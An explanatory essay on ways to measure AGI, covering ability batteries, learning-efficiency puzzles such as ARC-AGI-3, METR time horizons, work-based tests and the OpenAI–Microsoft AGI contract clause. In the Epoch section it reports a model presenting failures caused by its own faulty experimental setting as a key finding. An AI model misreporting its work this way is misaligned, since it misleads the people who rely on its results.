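Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". The 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the sceptic from the bet with Brundage. They leave out physical skills, and they don't claim that their score predicts which jobs AI will automate. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total:

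| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
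| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
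| Total | | 27 | 57 |

People grade the answers by hand. The paper describes tasks and gives examples, but graders can use whatever tests are best at the time. Each ability has several parts, each worth a few points. For memory retrieval, GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently but none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. One question used to check for invented facts is about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened.

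The battery has no fixed set of questions, so developers have less to train on, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword questions in case a model has seen them. But two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, which is hard when a total of 57 is given without a margin of error.

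The equal weights give odd results at the lower levels of the battery, even though they look neutral. For example, moving a mouse quickly is worth one point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, that their examples are specific to English, and that the knowledge questions cover only some subjects.

It is also unclear how a real well-educated adult would score. Full marks require mastery of everything on the list, including calculus, the Congress of Vienna and keeping a musical beat, and very few graduates have that. In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, GPT-5's score of 57 per cent doesn't mean it was 57 per cent of the way to a human mind.

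The scores date from October 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted that no system was likely to reach 100 per cent within a year, but nobody can check that properly without official scores for models released since then.

Some progress since then would not raise the total score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a system with equally poor memory that also solved the Navier–Stokes problem would score no higher. This is a fair consequence of defining AGI by human level, but it means the total mostly measures what a system still lacks.

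### What should the abilities add up to?

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This takes 10 points off its total, a loss that strengths elsewhere can offset. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'".

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

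(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0.

By this rule, GPT-5 had made no progress towards AGI, which is hard to believe of a model that got full marks in mathematics and writing.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for something in between. He used a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

total(p) = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p).

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* bring the total closer to the lowest score. Fourati averaged the totals for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowered GPT-5's score from an ordinary average of 58 per cent to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent.

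Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive floor, which is why his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 per cent rather than 0. The result depends far too much on the floor chosen. With GPT-5's published scores, a floor of one-millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15 per cent, while a floor of one-hundredth gives 39. The higher floor would also raise Fourati's combined figure from 24 to about 36 per cent. A failed memory test gives us no basis for choosing between these floors.

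Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. These scores are closer to 24 than to 58. But percentages on two different exams need not match, even if both exams measure the same thing. If the puzzles had been harder, the same comparison would have favoured a formula that produces lower scores.

The totals also depend on how we divide up the abilities. McGrew mentions a recent proposal to split long-term storage and retrieval, which CHC had treated as a single broad ability. Suppose the exam had kept them together and given GPT-5 the average of its two scores, 20 per cent. The table compares this with the published profile, and with a case that Fourati considers, in which memory storage improves from 0 to 30 per cent:

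| Rule | Published profile | Storage improves to 30% | Storage and retrieval merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% | 20% |

Merging two categories raises the geometric mean as much as a real improvement in memory does. Dividing abilities more finely lowers it, because more of the scores are zero. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score there fell from 70 per cent to 19 because the model had failed a single-point section on adapting to an unstated rule.

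How far one ability makes up for another depends on the work, so no formula can settle it. Someone translating a letter hardly needs to remember last week's letters, but a colleague who forgets every meeting is a serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Slaughter, in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, explains that trainees learn to distrust a total IQ score when its parts differ widely, although existing research challenges this rule. The total may still predict how a person with uneven scores will do at school. This only weakly supports using a total for AI systems. Researchers can compare children's IQ scores with their school results, but nobody has made an equivalent comparison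 for the AGI score. An AI system's abilities can also be more uneven than those of most schoolchildren, with full marks in mathematics but no ability to form new memories.

Each score in a profile contains some error, and the difference between two scores contains the error of both. If two scores each have a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so a 5-point gap between a system's reasoning and attention scores could easily be noise.

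### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-5's zero for memory storage also reflects a decision about what counts as part of the system. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it very long inputs to reread, or by letting it search for facts it can't reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. They point out that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

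This seems right about the systems of 2025, but the principle is hard to apply consistently. GPT-5 took the exam in a mode that let it write out its reasoning before answering some questions. That also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, yet the model lost no points for it. If the objection is to the expense or unreliability of a workaround, graders could measure those directly. And if a future system kept perfect notes and consulted them as easily as people remember recent events, it would be odd to give it zero for memory because the notes were in a separate program.

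A score of 100 per cent might therefore be good evidence that a system is AGI, but a lower score would be much weaker evidence that it isn't. Several limited programs might together do everything an educated adult can do, yet each might fail an exam if tested alone.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that tools can spoil a test, because a system that looks up historical dates online is no longer showing what it remembers. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools. Their rule is the better way to decide whether a system can do what people do, but tests without tools better show which part of it needs work.

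### DeepMind's ten faculties

DeepMind's list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately.

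Their procedure starts with a set of tasks for each faculty. Developers should not see the tasks in advance, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, and some should be easy for people, since machines sometimes fail at those. Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. The testers then report, for each faculty, what percentage of these people the system beats.

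This method answers several complaints about the AGI exam. The standard is a group of actual people, and averaging doesn't obscure a system's severe weakness in one ability. But the paper illustrates the method with imaginary systems and doesn't profile a real one.

It also doesn't fully avoid the problem of combining scores. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. Then only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten, so about 91 per cent of people would fail a test that required this of an AGI. By symmetry, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only about 9 per cent of people on all ten.

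In its strongest example, the paper describes a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as matching almost anyone in the sample. This description holds up better, because at most 1 per cent of people beat the system on any one faculty, so at least 90 per cent beat it on none of the ten.

It is hard to show that a system has reached the 99th percentile. In a sample of 200 adults, the top one per cent is two people, so the claim depends on their scores, and one of them may just have had a good day. If exactly two people beat the system, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such adults who would beat it runs from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, which puts the system anywhere from about the 96th percentile to the 99.9th. If 20 out of 2,000 adults beat the system, the range narrows to between about 98.5 and 99.4.

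Testers could decide that a system passes if no more than two of the 200 beat it. A system whose true position was exactly the 99th percentile would then pass on one faculty with probability

0.99²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ + 19,900 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.68.

If the results for the ten faculties were independent, the system would pass on all of them only about 2 per cent of the time. The real chance would be higher, because the same people take every test and their abilities are correlated. A system at the 98th percentile would pass on any one faculty about 24 per cent of the time. Burnell and colleagues call for testers to report uncertainty, and say that even this result would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

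### A contest to write the missing tests

DeepMind had a list of faculties but lacked good tests for half of them. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It ran on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants had a month to compete for $200,000 in prizes, including four grand prizes of $25,000. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by someone who entered a test of executive functions, says the aim was to separate models that solve a new problem from those that match it to something in their training data.

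DeepMind had promised results on 1 June, and a dispute followed. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Another went to an entry that users of the forum Hacker News called "blatant AI slop", meaning careless work written by an AI. The article, an opinion piece about software tools, mostly relays the forum's complaints. It doesn't name the disputed entry, show that an AI wrote it or examine whether the test works.

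Even if the accusation is true, it only concerns who wrote the entry, which is also what judges decide in an imitation test. A test of attention could be good or bad whether a machine or a person wrote it. To find out whether the winning tests are good, researchers would have to give them to people and models and make the comparisons that Campbell and Fiske asked for, which is a lot to expect from a month's work.

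DeepMind has continued to use contests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly (2026) announced another contest in November, along with 544 prompts that test the reliability of language models. Reliability is not one of the ten faculties, but it affects all of them, since a system that solves a problem once may fail it on the next attempt.

### Differences between people and the abilities of one machine

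Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. Suppose a test asks adults whether the person they talked to this morning is the same one they are talking to now. Nearly everyone gets it right, so the scores barely vary and can't correlate with anything. The analysis will miss this ability, however important it is. A theory built from such data can leave out abilities that every healthy person has, including some that a machine may lack.

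Long-term memory storage is on the CHC list because some people remember better than others. The list may omit basic abilities that vary little between people. DeepMind's list has an advantage because Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. When a patient loses an ability after a brain injury, researchers can identify that ability even if everyone else has it. Burnell and colleagues still describe their ten faculties as a hypothesis, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world by laser.

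Psychologists can also keep tests short because human abilities are correlated. A person who is good at repeating strings of digits will usually be good at other working-memory tasks, so a few minutes of digits can be used to estimate performance on the rest. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text, none in sound and a quarter of the marks in images, so a text-only test would have badly overestimated its working memory for sound and images. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing each kind separately, but they still use every task in the battery to represent others that nobody tested. As with measurement invariance, researchers have to check whether the human pattern holds for machines.

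Speed is an example of a human ability that can lose its meaning when applied to AI. In CHC, it is one of the broad abilities on which people differ, and a person can't buy more of it. But a company can make the same model answer faster by renting better chips, which could raise the model's AGI score by several points without changing any of its answers.

A list of human abilities is still useful. Anyone who claims that a system can do whatever people can do should be able to say how well it learns, remembers and plans, and CHC is a much better source of such questions than a five-minute conversation. But the list can't provide evidence that the answers matter outside the test. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people. Both expectations are plausible, but researchers still have to test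 them by watching systems do the work.

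## Is speed of learning or real work a better measure?

A test of general intelligence can measure how quickly a system learns something new, or whether it can do work that people pay for, instead of starting from a list of human abilities. On either kind of test, a machine doesn't score higher for seeming human or lower for outperforming people.

The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of test. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a leading test of learning, but only 65 per cent when the research group Epoch AI marked it by the standard used for Epoch's own staff.

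### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any possible machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts in an environment, receives observations and rewards in return, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is

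Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is a single environment, such as a maze or a game against a particular opponent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a total reward of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
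- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Collecting half the reward in the first adds 512 times as much to an agent's score as collecting all of it in the second. An agent that excels at one complicated game would therefore score far below one that does passably in many simple situations.

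Nobody can calculate this score exactly. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to run all the shorter ones and see what they produce. Some of them would run forever, and no general method can identify which. There are also infinitely many environments. Researchers can approximate the score with a sample of simple environments, but the weights depend on the programming language they choose, because a 10-bit program in one language may need 20 bits in another. Legg and Hutter defined machine intelligence more exactly than anyone else has, but they did not provide a usable test of it.

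### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data or build their own knowledge into a program. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill across a range of tasks. Without the weights and averages in his full formula, the central part is

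generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much the new situations differ from those the system has already met. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 990, their scores are proportional to 1/20 and 1/1,000, so the first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

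Chollet also defined these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. As a practical substitute, he wrote a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes, which limits the advantage of prior knowledge, and the few examples give the test-taker very little experience to learn from.

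ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a contest on it and that the best score on the hidden puzzles was 24 per cent. The year's defining technique was a loop in which a system repeatedly improves a program for solving a single puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. The score compares a system's number of actions with the human baseline, so a system that finishes a game by trying everything scores badly.

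The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it. This excludes anyone who got stuck, so the baseline is harder to match than the typical person's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. A score below 100 per cent can therefore be better than most people's.

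### Two scores for one model

Astra's result depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can see and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. A second harness preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six settings for how much it should reason:

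| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At the same "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. Memory also mattered much more than effort, since Astra's worst result with its reasoning preserved was 34 points above its best result without it.

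OpenAI had complained about the same problem in July 2026. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent after OpenAI changed two memory settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

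The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is too harsh. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no hints about a game, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Astra even when Sol's reasoning was preserved. The comparison is rough because the two models' scores come from different sets of games, and ARC Prize says a prizewinning entrant found that results on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. But the gap is about 60 points, which is much too large for the harness to explain.

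If the test is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns, 99.9 per cent seems the better estimate for Astra. With the standard harness, Astra kept only its notes from one move to the next, so its score depended partly on how well it took notes. The people in ARC Prize's study had no notepad, but they could remember their thinking from earlier moves. On this measure, much of the gap between Astra's scores is what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation caused by something the test isn't meant to measure.

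ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness. It wants to compare every company's models through the same interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The test therefore also measures note-taking, which Chollet's definition does not require. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled, so readers can choose the one that suits their question.

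### What a perfect score leaves open

At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average. This result is more impressive because ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

However, counting actions measures only part of Chollet's denominator, because it includes experience inside the game but not what the system knew beforehand. A model trained on thousands of similar games may finish quickly without being an unusually fast learner, even if the test games stay secret.

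ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said from the start that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when it published Astra's results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people learn has neither. Inferring from scores on these games that a system can acquire "any skill" is extrapolation in Kane's sense, and ARC Prize's report on Astra includes no outcomes outside the games to support it.

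Results from another game provide a little support. Epoch AI has models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* eight times for practice and then twice for a score, and counts the better of the two. It first found that AI did not improve with practice. Since Astra's release, it has seen leading models beat the median human on average. This fits Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, but to show that practice helped, we would have to compare these scores with the same models' scores without practice.

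Low scores have been misleading too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard, yet it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

### How long a task can a system do?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors at METR (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a system succeeds at on half its attempts. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, because the two hours measure how hard the task is for a person.

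METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, and falls back on estimates for some tasks. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

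P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / h))).

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. If h is two hours and b is 0.6, the system has a 23 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80 per cent chance of completing a 24-minute one. A company that needs a success rate of 80 per cent should therefore plan around 24-minute tasks.

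A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some and always fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it completely for those, while a user with different tasks might find it useless.

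In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which multiplies it by eight each year.

Systems have improved faster than METR can write hard tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but few tasks were too hard for the newest models. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a system completes nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half is beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

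Other modelling choices matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the 50 per cent horizon by 10 to 15 per cent, a small change compared with a doubling. But the roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families of similar tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 230 unrelated tasks would.

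In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements of AI's ability to help with AI research. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

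These failures are relevant to the main alternative explanation for long horizons, which is that METR's original tasks are unusually tidy. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks, which can pass a program that no colleague would want to maintain.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models help with real research. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a correlation between benchmarks, but the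 pilot covered only one task and two models. It also measured people working with AI rather than AI working alone, which is what a time horizon measures.

### Work that a client would accept

GDPval comes closer to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

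The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI on old freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

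Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared these two tests with APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. The table combines their figures with a newer result for the Remote Labor Index:

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
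| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent on GDPval consists of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. A model that was only as good as the professionals, and tied as often, would win 43 per cent of the time and score 57 per cent, so GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly above that level. But a slightly clumsy email and a disastrous mistake in a medical quotation would both count as one loss.

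GDPval's tasks also come with everything the worker needs, and nobody asks the client a question or revises a draft. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think even top scores would show only that people can delegate more tasks, not that AI can take over whole jobs. About 5 per cent of GDPval tasks require forecasts for a period that has since passed, so a model may now be able to look up what happened.

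In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1932 on GDPval-AA, its own later variant of GDPval. That score can't update GDPval's comparison with people because it ranks models against one another and includes no human work.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP. They leave out industries such as government and real estate, and prefer fields where advanced AI will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. This is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but a test of general ability that did the same would leave out much of what people do.

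### Why the freelance test is harder

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best system at launch automated 2.5 per cent of projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported that Fable 5 automated 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Fable 5's rate is about 12 to 21 per cent.

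Better models explain only part of the increase. The newer ones also had better software and up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent criticised their work so they could revise it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the others usually had $50, because it costs more for the same amount of text. The result is still fair, since a client can pay for the same help, but the 15.8 per cent measures the combined effect of the model, software, time, budget and second agent.

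The projects are also a good test of time horizons. If longer work is harder for AI, the success rate should fall as the freelancer's hours rise. The Center for AI Safety found that the rate stayed flat or rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some art or coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The time horizon may still work well for software, where METR developed it, but it has no clear meaning for remote work in general.

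Appearances can also mislead evaluators. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed the model's flaws.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge agreed with people about older models. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for people, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models nearly correctly. A test can therefore show which model is better without being accurate enough to determine whether any of them has reached a threshold.

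### One employer's standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from graphics to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would hand over a task entirely only if a model met 100 per cent.

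A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that a system is 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the missing requirements may be the hardest. In one task, Astra set a limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A researcher who had to find this mistake might have saved little time by delegating the experiment.

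Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work.

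This test has the most direct link to an outside outcome. Before the October round, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. But removing tasks that models can do holds the average down, so a steady score over several rounds could hide real progress. Epoch's staff also write the requirements and mark the work, and another employer might accept a cluttered graphic that Epoch would reject.

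### Good learners and good workers

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with its 65 per cent at Epoch. A game has a definite goal, and a player can test whether a move brings it closer to that goal. In Epoch's pilot experiment, Astra had to notice for itself that something had gone wrong, and it drew the wrong conclusion despite having plenty of evidence. A game with fixed rules may rarely expose that kind of failure.

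Being good at a job and learning quickly don't always go together. An experienced accountant may be slow to learn a new game, while a clever teenager who masters it in minutes can't prepare a company's accounts. A developer could train a model on spreadsheets until it was an excellent bookkeeper, and it might still fail at an unfamiliar job. Chollet would not consider such a model very intelligent, but it would still be useful to an employer who needed a bookkeeper.

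Capable models can also be good at different kinds of work, so a software company and a mathematics department could not both rely on a single work score to choose a model. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

Tests of real work are the better measure for a claim that AI can replace workers, because they are much closer to the job. They are of little use for jobs that nobody has tested or that don't exist yet. A test of learning could in principle cover those, since a system that learns anything quickly should be able to learn a new job. Astra's results are evidence against relying on ARC-AGI-3 for that purpose, though they come from one model and one employer. They may also be a little unfair to Astra, because few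 new employees meet the standard on their first day. To find out whether a good learner becomes a good worker, Epoch would have to correct a model's mistakes, give it similar tasks for several weeks and measure how quickly it improved.

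## What happened when AGI was written into a contract?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A definition this vague may do little harm in a statement of principles. But OpenAI and Microsoft also made valuable rights depend on AGI, so someone had to be able to decide whether it had arrived.

The companies published only some of the terms. The rest come from court exhibits and press reports, which don't always agree.

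### The Charter's wording in a contract

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" and then follows the Charter's wording. The singular "system" could have mattered, because a collection of specialised programs might together outperform people at most work even if no single one did.

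Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Willison describes the clause as ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, while GeekWire, a Seattle news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and got only a few minutes' warning when the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

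Jin (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* that some Microsoft executives had objected to the clause from the start as arbitrary and unenforceable, but that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI.

They had a point, because "most economically valuable work" can be read in more than one way. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $20,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $80,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers but can't lift a box beats people at 40 per cent of the jobs, which is less than half. But the office workers earn $3.2 million of the $4.4 million paid in wages, so measured by wages, it beats people at 73 per cent of the work.

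Even a small change of wording could change whether a system counts as AGI. Fortune summarised OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks *as well as* a human or better. The Charter contains neither qualification, and both make AGI easier to reach.

### A test in dollars

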